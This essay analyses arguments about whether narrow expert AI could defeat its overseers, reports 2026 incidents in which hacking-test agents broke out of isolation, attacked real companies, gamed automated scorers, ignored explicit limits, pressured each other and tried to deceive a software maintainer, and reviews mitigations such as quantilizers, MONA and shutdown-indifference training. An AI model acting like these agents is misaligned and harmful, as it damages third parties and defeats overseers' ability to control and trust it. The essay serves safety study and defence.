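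In Christiano's second mechanism, which could occur even with accurate measurements, an AI acquires a long-term goal by accident during training. If it understands its situation, it has a reason to score well, because a bad score would lead training to change the goal. Almost any long-term goal would therefore produce the same good behaviour as a sincere wish to do the task, and no test of behaviour during training could tell them apart. Christiano gave about a 25% chance that this becomes a serious problem, soon enough to matter and resistant to simple fixes.

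Edelman considered this speculative but plausible. He pointed out that an AI whose goal is to do the task can learn directly from many rounds of training, while one with a hidden goal has to work out each time why it should behave well. That extra reasoning could be a handicap, so training might favour the AI without a hidden goal. He also argued that Hypothesis 2 needs hidden goals to arise almost every time, since otherwise people could use the systems without them. Christiano agreed that it would help if hidden goals arose only sometimes, but said people would still have to find out which systems had them.

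A second AI expert may not be a reliable check on the first. Christiano warned that if people depend on AI to contain other AI, and most of those systems have similar problems, the AIs doing the containing may not side with people. A company that used two copies of one model as agent and monitor would face this risk. But he thought computer security was unusual in that defenders might eventually win even against much more capable attackers.

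### Chaos, growth and simple plans

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy objected to the essay's appeal to chaos. She argued that long-range forecasts become useless in systems that vary within fixed bounds, such as the weather, but that wealth and technology have no bounds on the relevant scale and have grown for a very long time. On her view, an AI could therefore plan to have more resources in ten years without predicting the events of any particular day.

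A casino cannot predict where the ball will land on the next spin, but it can be confident of a profit over the year. Similarly, an agent whose resources grew by 1% a week would have about 68% more after a year, even if something unexpected happened every week.

Barak answered that the predictable part of the future is usually simple enough for people to see too, and that the rest is noise. Complicated strategies also tend to be more sensitive to noise than simple ones. This is a reasonable reply to the idea of an AI with incomprehensible ten-year schemes. But a casino's advantage is simple, and it still wins because it has better odds on every bet. Similarly, if an AI had a small edge in each of many short contests, people could understand what was happening and still lose.

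Kosoy also thought that people would struggle to tell their short-term AI what to do, since "prevent hacking" is hard to define. Barak considered hacking fairly well defined, because people catalogue security flaws and can check whether an attack works. Kosoy conceded that hacking was an especially bad example for her argument, but noted that fully specifying a realistic system would take a colossal effort. Even a proof of security covers only what is included in its model of the system, and an attacker may exploit a hardware fault that was left out. Both are right, since it is easy to check that an attack works but very hard to check that no attack exists. This difference tends to favour the attacker.

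Other readers questioned whether a dangerous AI needs long-term strategy at all. If its advantage lies in short technical tasks, it can choose a short, simple plan made up of them. A reader of Barak's blog argued that an AI has to find only one strategy that gives it a significant advantage, so the essay would need to show that none exists. That asks too much, since nobody can prove this about any opponent. But the point about simple plans is the most important reply for the security agent. To keep a login that it should have given up, the agent only needs to be better than a technician at one thing for perhaps an afternoon.

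A short plan can still fail at any step that requires a different skill, as with the bank clerk. It also has to achieve something lasting in a short time. Keeping a login for an afternoon is far from permanent control, and the more an agent wants to keep, the more it has to deal with people who have noticed and are responding. It is then in the kind of long contest in which Barak and Edelman expect people to do well. One reader added that people would have an advantage in winning allies, because others would trust a human with AI advisers more than an AI acting alone. Another reader wondered how long the human would really be in charge, which is the same worry Sotala raises about an adviser whose advice nobody dares to ignore.

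### What has aged since 2022

The essay's account of reinforcement learning is now its most outdated part. Barak and Edelman wrote that the method had achieved very limited success outside games and other simple settings. Companies have since used it to train reasoning models, and the best models can now take on a week's worth of human work.

The exponential calculation is still correct, but models now first learn from an enormous amount of text, which makes dead ends much rarer. If the chance of a dead end falls from 1% per step to 0.1%, the chance of getting through 1,000 steps rises from 0.004% to 37%, which gives training plenty of successes to reward. Long tasks also tend to provide clues along the way, such as a program that starts to run.

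In 2022, one reader offered to bet on whether AI systems could operate mostly on their own for long periods by 2026. Barak replied that such a system would be made of pieces that each make progress a person can understand. A self-driving car might cross the United States, but nobody would train it by rewarding it only if it got from New York to Los Angeles. This prediction has held up better than the general claim. Today's agents break long jobs into smaller steps, but developers also reward models for the final result, which is closer to rewarding the car only for reaching Los Angeles than Barak expected.

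The prediction that developers would train powerful systems on short-term objectives is partly right. Predicting the next word is still the foundation of training, but no longer all of it. In *All of benedelman's Comments + Replies*, the reader Sam Marks raised the related difficulty that a model could learn to write plans for long-term profit by imitating plans that people wrote. Writing a plan is a short task, so training for it avoids the problem of distant rewards. Edelman replied that he would still call the goal long-term, because success depends on long-term results. Agents now commonly work from plans that a language model has written.

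The evidence for Barak and Edelman's claim about where long-term goals come from is mixed. Models often cheat on the task in front of them, which fits what Barak and Edelman would expect from short-term training. But they also wrote that an AI by default maximises the objective it was trained on, and emergent misalignment doesn't fit that description. Models trained to write insecure code went on to praise Nazis, which nothing in that training rewarded. These experiments produced bad characters more clearly than long-term goals, so they don't refute the claim, but they make it harder to infer a model's goals from the length of its training tasks.

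Extracting short-term components from a long-term system still looks difficult. Christiano saw no convincing example of it, and Edelman agreed that it would probably be extremely hard. On self-improvement, Christiano estimated that doubling research effort might let developers achieve the same performance with a quarter of the computing power. If that is roughly right, self-improvement has limits, but they may be too high to offer much protection.

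The claim about long horizons has held up best, although it remains mostly untested. By the essay's definition, even a week's work is a short-term task, and nobody has compared an AI with a human chief executive over ten years. The closest recent support comes from *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, in which Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had leading agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

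This fits the prediction that AI engineers will be more useful than AI executives, but perhaps for a different reason. Barak and Edelman base the prediction on the world's unpredictability, which would be a permanent limit. The gap that Kapoor and colleagues describe might exist because developers can't easily train a model on work that no automatic test can grade, and better training could narrow it. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests as models improve. Under either explanation, AI would be strong at hacking, since an attack visibly works or doesn't. That makes it more likely that an AI will have great technical skill but mediocre judgement about everything around the technical work.

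Kapoor and colleagues also agree that greater capability doesn't translate directly into power. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace at which it transforms society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. Two of them had already developed this position in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet. A new drug, for example, still has to go through clinical trials, however fast an AI designs it. Such delays restrain an AI that works through institutions, but they offer less protection against one that acts directly on a computer network, where nobody has to approve each step.

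They mainly recommend a broad range of defences, and they call resilience the most neglected. In the model of repeated attempts, most countermeasures lower the chance that an attempt succeeds or raise the chance of catching the agent, while resilience reduces what a success is worth. A 69% chance of eventual failure is a serious nuisance if the company can rebuild its network by the next morning from backups that the agent never had access to, but it could be the end of the company if the only backups are on the network that the agent runs.

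## What expert AI agents did with bounded hacking tasks in July 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that AI agents taking hacking tests had attacked real organisations outside those tests. These incidents are the closest thing so far to a real test of whether a narrow expert would defeat its overseers. The agents were very good at hacking and much worse at judging their own situation, and professionals had built the defences around them. But their objectives were bounded. Each task ended when the agent found a hidden piece of text or reached a similar target, so the agent didn't need lasting power to complete it.

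### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to obtain a secret text, called a flag, from another computer. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the instructions made clear that an agent could use only the specified flaw and would fail if it used any other method. OpenAI also intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

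Many of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports 198 tasks that none of the company's models had ever solved. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be beaten in the intended way.

In early July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough computing budget to work for days. METR counted about 1,200 that found a way to communicate, and they sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

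OpenAI later established that between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They also attacked OpenAI itself and had administrator access to one of its research clusters by 19 July. METR found that most of the agents joined the attack mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, hoping to get it to pass tasks they couldn't solve.

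The attack gained the agents nothing. Most of them already had the right flag, which they had worked out by cheating, but they had read about a stricter check, which OpenAI wasn't using, and believed the flag alone wouldn't be enough. The agents had discovered previously unknown flaws in professional software, but they misunderstood their own test, and some spent days acting on that mistake.

The agents understood the rules much better than the scoring. METR found that they often acknowledged in their reasoning that Hugging Face was out of bounds. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part. A few refused, and another agent vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it regarded the email as manipulation. METR found only three to six agents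 that considered alerting a human, and none did.

### Which of OpenAI's defences held

The isolation around the agents failed, but OpenAI had several chances to act before they reached Hugging Face. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a test run, and the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop it. A week later, the agents' activity crashed a shared service. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the agents' messages, and resumed testing on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI both missed the signs and failed to act on them.

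OpenAI's staff had these warnings, but the people responsible for security did not yet realise that separate agents were working together, so each warning seemed less serious than it was.

The attack had mostly wound down before anyone stopped it. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at once, and METR couldn't find out why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI responded to a new alert on 19 July, linked it to Hugging Face the next day, and had stopped all use of the research model by 25 July. People could still regain control, so the incident wasn't a loss of control, but OpenAI called it a "warning shot" for one.

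OpenAI had not applied several safeguards it uses for customers. When it tested them afterwards, its normal instructions and surrounding software made the agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same kind of test. A system that monitors models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Both results are encouraging, but OpenAI had improved its monitoring with the incident in mind, which made this attack easier to catch.

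### The UK institute's test

AISI's incident began on 25 July, during tests of seven models on two cyber ranges. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools, and had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of these actions, and a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other two.

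Such actions occurred in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) and 1 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 (3%). The other five models took none in their combined 44 runs. The samples are small, and most of the Mythos 5 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, but the difference suggests that the test conditions alone didn't determine what the agents did.

In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and to deceive its maintainer into approving the code. The maintainer refused. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI considered this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without being specifically instructed to.

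AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff contained the incident within about an hour of finding it. No agent tried to break out of its test environment, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

The maintainer's refusal is a real example of the advantage people have over a narrow expert. The agent had the technical skill to write the code, but it couldn't persuade a maintainer who had reason to be suspicious to accept it. However, AISI warned that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on somebody being vigilant. A busy maintainer on another project might have approved the code.

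### What Anthropic found in its own records

After OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models might have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described six runs, the earliest from April, in which agents broke into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

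The agents again had to find a flag inside a fictional company's network. According to the instructions, they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The instructions also put no limits on where to look.

Three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target. In all four runs, it eventually recognised that the company was real and kept going.
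- **Claude Mythos 5** released malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. It had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then talked itself into believing that the internet was simulated. Part of its evidence was that the computers gave the year as 2026.
- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company. It then realised that the company was real and stopped.

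Anthropic first took the third case as a hopeful sign that newer models behave better. But when it reran the model from points in the same transcript, the model usually continued the attack, so the good outcome may have been luck.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" because the agents had received false information about where they were. It later concluded that the models' biased reasoning and recklessness were also causes. When its researchers edited the evidence in Mythos 5's transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model became more willing to admit that it might do harm, but it kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

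Anthropic then built a simulated version of the test. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Their 30% rate may therefore overstate how often they would harm a real company, though Mythos 5 had also said it was in a simulation while attacking a real company.

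The incident also exposed a weakness in automated oversight. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Another monitor, which blocks actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour.

### Why the agents went so far

The three sets of tests differed in ways that help to separate the possible causes. For example, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that Anthropic's agents had internet access by accident, while AISI gave its agents access deliberately.

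| | OpenAI | AISI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Internet access** | Blocked, until agents got around the block | Allowed | Open by mistake, and agents were told there was none |
| **Limits in the instructions** | Only one permitted method | No specific ban on targeting people through the internet | None on where to look |
| **Could agents finish as intended?** | Often not | Yes, but some instructions implied otherwise | Some couldn't reach the intended target |
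| **Contact between agents** | About 1,200 exchanged messages | Some reused what others had left behind | None |

**Impossible tasks** clearly contributed. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. In Anthropic's tests, two of the models looked elsewhere after they had trouble reaching the fictional target. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into real systems after it tried to abandon its task and couldn't.

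But difficulty isn't enough by itself. AISI saw some agents go beyond their limits even when they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly. And if OpenAI launched 20,000 agents and spread them evenly over the tasks, about 4,400 would have had an unsolved one, several times the number that ever used the message board. (Some of the others may simply not have run for long enough to find it.)

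**Trained persistence** is a plausible reason some agents didn't give up. OpenAI had trained its research model to keep working on hard problems and to collaborate with other agents. The more reasoning an agent did, the more likely it was to join the message board, partly because an agent that works longer has more time to come across other agents' messages.

**Rewarded cheating** has the most direct evidence. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model and found agents earning rewards for the kind of behaviour that later caused trouble. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it exactly and earned a high reward. Another had to publish a post with a particular timestamp but had no tool for setting it. It took control of the computer it was using, changed the time and also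 earned a reward.

During that run, agents increasingly probed systems they weren't supposed to touch, and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication became more common. The model had also trained during weeks when agents were already leaving each other messages, so it had been able to practise. OpenAI says only that these rewards may have contributed. That caution seems right, since nobody has trained a similar model without the rewards for comparison. Anthropic looked for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single cause. The bias appeared in training but didn't become more common as training went on.

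**Missing prohibitions** probably mattered in two of the three cases. AISI hadn't told its agents to avoid deceiving people, because it hadn't been clear that models with safety training needed that instruction. Anthropic thinks its agents would probably have stayed off the internet if the instructions had specified which systems were in scope. When its researchers reran Opus 4.7 with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead significantly less often. In the third case, OpenAI's agents had an explicit limit on their methods, and hundreds of them ignored it.

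The agents also influenced each other. One planned to run code on Hugging Face's systems but paused, reasoning that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first one carried on as though somebody with authority had given permission.

### Literal obedience or the pursuit of a score

Observers disagree about whether the agents followed their instructions too literally or put a high score ahead of those instructions. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security expert Schneier (2026) calls this "genie behavior", as if the agents had granted a wish exactly as worded. Fortune (2026) similarly describes OpenAI's agents as "just completing a task", and quotes a Hugging Face employee who had studied the attack and thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

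Much of what happened at AISI and Anthropic can reasonably be described as literal obedience. The agents had to find something, nobody had ruled out looking in the wrong places, and they looked there. That description doesn't fit OpenAI's agents, because an agent that followed their instructions to the letter would have used the one permitted method or failed. OpenAI's agents knowingly broke the wording of their instructions, and they kept working after they had the flag because they thought it wouldn't earn a pass. Better instructions alone are therefore not enough to prevent a repeat.

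The pursuit of a score doesn't explain all of the agents' behavior either. METR found agents that volunteered for experiments likely to end their own runs, so that other agents could learn from the result. Many believed they had no chance of passing anyway and so had little to lose, but one still had a very large budget left and hesitated before agreeing. Agents also shared discoveries that did nothing for their own tasks. A habit of cooperation, carried over from training in which agents worked together, explains this better than a wish for a high score.

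The employee's remark is compatible with both views, because an agent can be careful not to damage anything while on a computer it should not be using.

### Wide means without a long-term goal

On paper, these tasks were bounded in almost every way, since each covered one target and ended with one piece of text. But a bounded objective can act like an open-ended one until the agent's budget runs out. This can happen when a task is impossible, because nothing the agent does will complete it. It can also happen after an agent has found a flag. The agents that already had one kept working to be more certain that it would count.

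The agents sought many of the things that instrumental convergence predicts. Some of OpenAI's agents stopped working on their own tasks and gathered access, credentials and information that might be useful to the group. Mythos 5 looked for money to buy a phone number so that it could open an account. It tried payment credentials and searched for cryptocurrency, but stopped when it found a way to open the account without paying. Resource-seeking should end this way when the goal is bounded, though an agent can do harm before it stops.

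None of the investigations found an agent with a long-term goal. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned tasks, no coordination and no attempts to evade oversight. OpenAI's agents tried hard to deceive their automated scorer, but METR found they rarely thought about hiding from people. Agents also volunteered for experiments that would end their own runs, which is hard to reconcile with a drive to survive. When Hugging Face cut off access, some of the remaining agents just waited or told the others that their credentials had stopped working.

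METR's search for such goals had limits. Its investigators had six days at OpenAI and couldn't run the research model. Because the transcripts were so long, the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read most of them. They also didn't examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Anthropic assessed its own models, although METR has agreed to investigate independently there too.

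The access an agent gains can last longer than its plans. In a separate test on 19 July, agents based on a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. They didn't need a goal that extended beyond their own test. A company that gave its security agent a new bounded job every day could have the same problem if each day's agent found and added to what earlier ones had left.

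### How this compares with earlier experiments

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that might lead to a loss of control. Three of them rated each study on whether it measured the intended property, whether it covered all of that property, and whether its results would carry over to real use. Overall, the team judged loss of control "weakly plausible".

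That phrase describes the strength and direction of the evidence. It isn't an estimate of probability, and it doesn't mean the danger is small. The verdict is weak mainly because the experiments were artificial, and none of the 19 studies scored highly on whether its results would hold in real use. The table shows the review's verdict on each property alongside what happened in the 2026 incidents.

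| Property | Verdict of Uuk and colleagues | The 2026 incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Weakly plausible | Agents worked for days and divided up tasks |
| Reward hacking | Weakly plausible | Hundreds of agents tried to get around a scorer |
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible | An agent tried to deceive a project's maintainer |
| Persuasion | Weakly plausible | The maintainer refused, but agents persuaded each other |
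| Goal misgeneralisation | Weakly plausible | Habits from training appeared in new settings, though their cause is uncertain |
| Self-preservation | Weakly plausible | Some agents agreed to end their own runs |
| Autonomous replication | Speculative | Anthropic found that none of its agents copied itself out |
| Situational awareness | Weakly implausible | Agents recognised that they were being tested, but misjudged how or where |

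The review covers only models available up to mid-2025, about a year older than those in the July incidents. Uuk and colleagues note that several of the properties were becoming more pronounced, so a weak verdict on older models is a poor guide to newer ones. But they chose studies partly by influence, which probably favoured striking results. They also left out the possibility that people would gradually give up control by handing decisions to AI.

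The 2026 incidents were more realistic than the experiments, since the servers, the companies and the maintainer were all real. They are especially strong evidence for reward hacking, because nobody had designed the situations to test whether the agents would do it. The evidence for self-preservation is no better than before, and arguably a little worse.

The incidents are much less useful for estimating how often agents behave like this. Agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of AISI's 122 runs, or about 1 in 12. In Anthropic's first review, they broke into real systems in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. The two figures aren't comparable, because AISI gave every agent internet access and counted less serious actions, while most of Anthropic's agents may never have had internet access. Both organisations had turned off safeguards that apply to ordinary users of the models. AISI saw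 no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing.

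## Ways to keep objectives bounded and what they cost

The easiest way to bound an objective is to write a bounded instruction. The directors could ask the security agent for a two-week audit of 40 named servers instead of telling it to keep the company secure. But OpenAI's agents had bounded instructions in July 2026, and hundreds of them ignored the limits. Researchers have therefore tried to build limits into how an agent chooses its actions, how it learns, or its preferences about shutdown. Others would avoid building a single agent at all, or ban the kinds of system they consider most dangerous.

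### Choosing at random from the better actions

A maximiser that searches for long enough may well choose an action that exploits a flaw in its score. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a milder rule in a paper for a 2016 workshop. The agent starts with a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a human technician might take, weighted by how often a technician would take them. It ranks these actions by score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random. Taylor called such an agent a quantilizer. With q = 1, it imitates the technician. As q shrinks towards 0, it becomes a maximiser limited to actions a technician might take.

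Suppose a technician takes action a with probability D(a). Keeping only the top fraction q makes each surviving action at most 1/q times as likely as before, so the quantilizer takes action a with probability at most D(a)/q. Adding up the harm from all actions gives

expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from ordinary behaviour.

Quantilizing limits harm to 10 times the ordinary level at q = 0.1 and 100 times at q = 0.01 (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). This holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. Taylor also proved that quantilizing is the best strategy among those that keep harm within this limit.

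Suppose again that one in 10,000 possible actions exploits a flaw in the security agent's score and outscores every honest action. A maximiser that searched widely would almost always choose an exploit. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would choose one 1% of the time, because exploits make up 0.0001/0.01 = 1% of the actions it keeps. With q = 0.0001, it would keep only exploits.

Many developers already use a similar method, in which a language model writes N answers and a second model picks the one it scores highest. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) explains that this becomes unreliable as N grows, because the chosen answers drift away from the typical ones that the second model can judge well. The method can choose an answer only if it is among the N, so it chooses any given answer at most N times as often as the language model would write it in a single attempt. Taking the best of 100 answers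 therefore has the same limit on harm as a quantilizer with q = 0.01.

### When the bound is useless

A limit of 100 times ordinary harm helps only if ordinary harm is very small. If one in a million of a technician's actions would destroy the company's records, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 might do so once in 10,000 decisions. An agent whose job never ends will eventually make 10,000 decisions, and by then the chance that it has destroyed the records could be 63%, compared with about 1% for a technician after the same number of actions.

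Choosing once among plans for the whole job would avoid this build-up, but it would require a realistic distribution of whole plans to choose from. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions, assuming that the hidden costs are independent.

The bound also gets weaker as people ask for more skill. If only one in a billion ordinary attempts finds a flaw in professional software, an agent needs a q of about one in a billion to find it reliably, and the bound then allows a billion times the ordinary harm. A quantilizer can be somewhat better than the people it learns from, but a company that wants a superhuman hacker would have to give up most of the protection.

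Carey (2019) identified another condition in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* The effects missing from the score must not include large benefits. Suppose half of a technician's actions do 100 units of harm that the score ignores, and the other half do 100 units of good that it also ignores. On average, the harm and good cancel out. But if the harmful half scores better, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 does 100 units of harm every time. When the missing effects can be arbitrarily large in both directions, only plain imitation keeps any guarantee. According to *When to use quantilization*, this is the right assumption for fully general, autonomous tasks, because their effects can spread so far.

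Carey tested quantilizers in three games with deliberately flawed scores, using recordings of human play as the ordinary behaviour. In one game, a simulated robot was supposed to hop forward, but its score measured how far it leaned. An agent that maximised the score leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers did better than maximisers in all three games by the true measure of performance. But they did substantially better than plain imitation only in the hopping game, at q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. Taylor's guarantee applied only in one of those two, a pinball game.

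MIRI expects that a quantilizer, unlike a satisficer, has no easy way to become a maximiser, because handing decisions to a maximiser would be bizarre under the ordinary distribution of actions. This was more reassuring in 2015 than it is now. If a company's technicians start AI helpers every day, delegating to an AI helper is ordinary behaviour, and a quantilizer might well do it.

### Approving each step in advance

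A different approach changes what an agent learns from. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for the rewards that come after it, so an agent can learn to use its early steps to set up a later cheat. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, remove that credit and put a person's judgement in its place:

- **Ordinary training:** reward for this step + expected rewards from later steps
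- **MONA:** reward for this step + an overseer's approval of it

The overseer, which can also be a model trained on people's judgements, approves each step based on how useful it seems likely to be, without seeing its results. An agent can still learn to carry out a long plan this way, but only if each step looks sensible in advance. This addresses Christiano's worry that judging an AI by its later results could lengthen its horizon.

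The researchers tested the method in three environments:

- **Writing tests and code.** A small Gemini model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code that had to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, followed by bad code. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but did better on a separate, high-quality set.
- **Deciding on loans.** A model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten version. The researchers rigged the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more sceptically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality missed this.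 With MONA, the model did about as well as it could without using nationality.
- **Pushing boxes.** An agent in a simple grid had to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it saw the box go in. With ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera with a box and then scored twice. With MONA, it didn't.

The loan test is the most relevant to the security agent because ordinary training led the model to evade a monitor in a way nobody had suggested to it. But both language-model tests had only two steps, whereas a hacking agent may take thousands.

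Farquhar and colleagues prove that their method gives an agent no incentive during training to control its later rewards. That doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because a model may already have a character that favours cheating, like the personas behind emergent misalignment. The method also doesn't prevent single-step cheats. In the programming environment, for instance, a model could write code that detects each test and prints the expected answer. Each step therefore has to be too small to do unacceptable damage, which is difficult to ensure for an agent with administrator rights, since one command can wipe a server.

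Overseers can also undo the protection by accident. In one version of the loan test, the researchers based approval on a frozen model copy's decision about the rewritten application. The model being trained soon learned to pass nationality to the frozen copy. To keep the protection, overseers have to base approval on whether a step seems good, even though checking its result would usually be more informative.

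The main drawback is that agents can't learn good strategies that people don't understand. In 2016, AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues accept this drawback. They did not recommend their method for the systems of early 2025, for which they preferred better monitoring.

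For the security agent, the loss might be smaller than in Go. An expert who would never have thought of an attack can often see why it would work once it is explained. Letting the agent explain its steps would preserve more of its skill, but the agent could then win approval with a misleading explanation, which is another single-step cheat.

### Agents that don't mind when they stop

MONA leaves open whether an agent would prefer to keep running. Even a slight preference for staying on could lead an agent to interfere with a shutdown button, so Elliott Thornley has proposed training agents without that preference. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024), Thornley, Roman and colleagues first tried this on simple agents in a grid.

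*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to more advanced agents and language models. In its example, an agent can collect a coin worth 2 before it shuts down, or press a button that delays shutdown and collect a coin worth 4. An ordinary agent always presses the button. The intended agent presses it half the time, and either way collects the best coin it can reach. It has preferences only between runs of the same length.

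To train this behaviour, the researchers put the agent in the same situation 32 times and lower its reward for repeating a run length. The reward for collecting a coin of value c in run i is

λ^(a − (i−1)/k) × c/m.

Here a is the number of earlier runs of the same length, k is the number of lengths available, m is the most the agent could have collected in a run of that length, and λ is a constant slightly below 1. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent's first two runs were both long. A third long run earns 0.9 times the basic reward c/m, while a short one earns about 1.11 times (1/0.9) that reward. The agent can't remember its earlier runs, so it can't alternate between lengths, and the best it can do is choose at random.

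In unfamiliar grids, the trained agents collected about 74% of the coin value available for the length they chose, compared with 64 to 67% for agents with ordinary training. The researchers hadn't expected any improvement, and suggest that choosing at random kept the agents from learning the training grids too closely. A small language model also learned the pattern almost perfectly, choosing the best long run 436 times and the best short run 564 times in 1,000 new cases.

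Checking whether models avoid shutdown in a new kind of situation is a better test. *Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice* reports newer results for two slightly larger models. The models could make longer runs more likely, but only by accepting a lower score at every run length. Doing so still raised the expected score, because longer runs scored more.

| Model | What the test measured | Without the training | With the training |
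|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | How often it chose to influence a human overseer | 91% | 47% |
| Qwen3-8B | Average probability of influencing shutdown | 62% | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Average probability of influencing shutdown | 42% | 23% |

The training roughly halved these rates. In the two newer models, influencing shutdown also stopped being the most likely choice in almost every case. But 30% is still high for an agent doing a long job. If it faced ten independent choices like this, it would influence its shutdown at least once about 97% of the time.

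Under Thornley's theory, an agent without preferences between run lengths will, given certain other conditions, never sacrifice anything to change when it stops. It may still affect its own shutdown if it gives up nothing by doing so. Most ways of resisting people take time or computing power, or lower the agent's score on the task. But an agent that is an expert hacker might be able to disable a cut-off with almost no sacrifice, in which case the theory offers little protection. When influencing shutdown required no sacrifice, the trained Qwen model was close to indifferent about doing it, as the theory predicts. The trained Llama model still tended to avoid it, which is safer but suggests that it had learned a cruder rule.

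The agent could also start helpers. In a discussion of the newer results, a defender of the proposal concedes that it doesn't guarantee against this, because helpers might be useful however long the agent runs. But exact copies would share the agent's indifference to shutdown, and the agent wouldn't sacrifice anything to hide them, so people would have a good chance of noticing.

Thorstad objects that such agents give up too much performance. He compares their reasoning to a bad argument for not paying taxes. Whether or not you go to jail, you would rather have kept your money, so you shouldn't pay. This argument ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Similarly, the trained agent does its best for each run length but ignores that it could achieve more by choosing a longer run.

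Suppose a short run yields 1 coin and a long run yields 100. An agent that chooses each equally often averages 50.5 coins, yet it gets the maximum score on the researchers' measure of usefulness, which only compares runs of the same length. Thorstad is right that the number of lost coins can grow without limit, but with two equally likely lengths, the agent can't lose more than half of what it would get by always choosing the better one. With ten equally likely lengths, the loss could reach 90%.

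Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. They expect the problem to be milder in the real world, where an agent can't simply pick a run length. The agent should act roughly like someone certain that nothing they do can change their chance of dying. That person might still start a ten-year project but wouldn't buy a smoke alarm. Nobody has yet tested whether agents trained this way are useful in realistic work.

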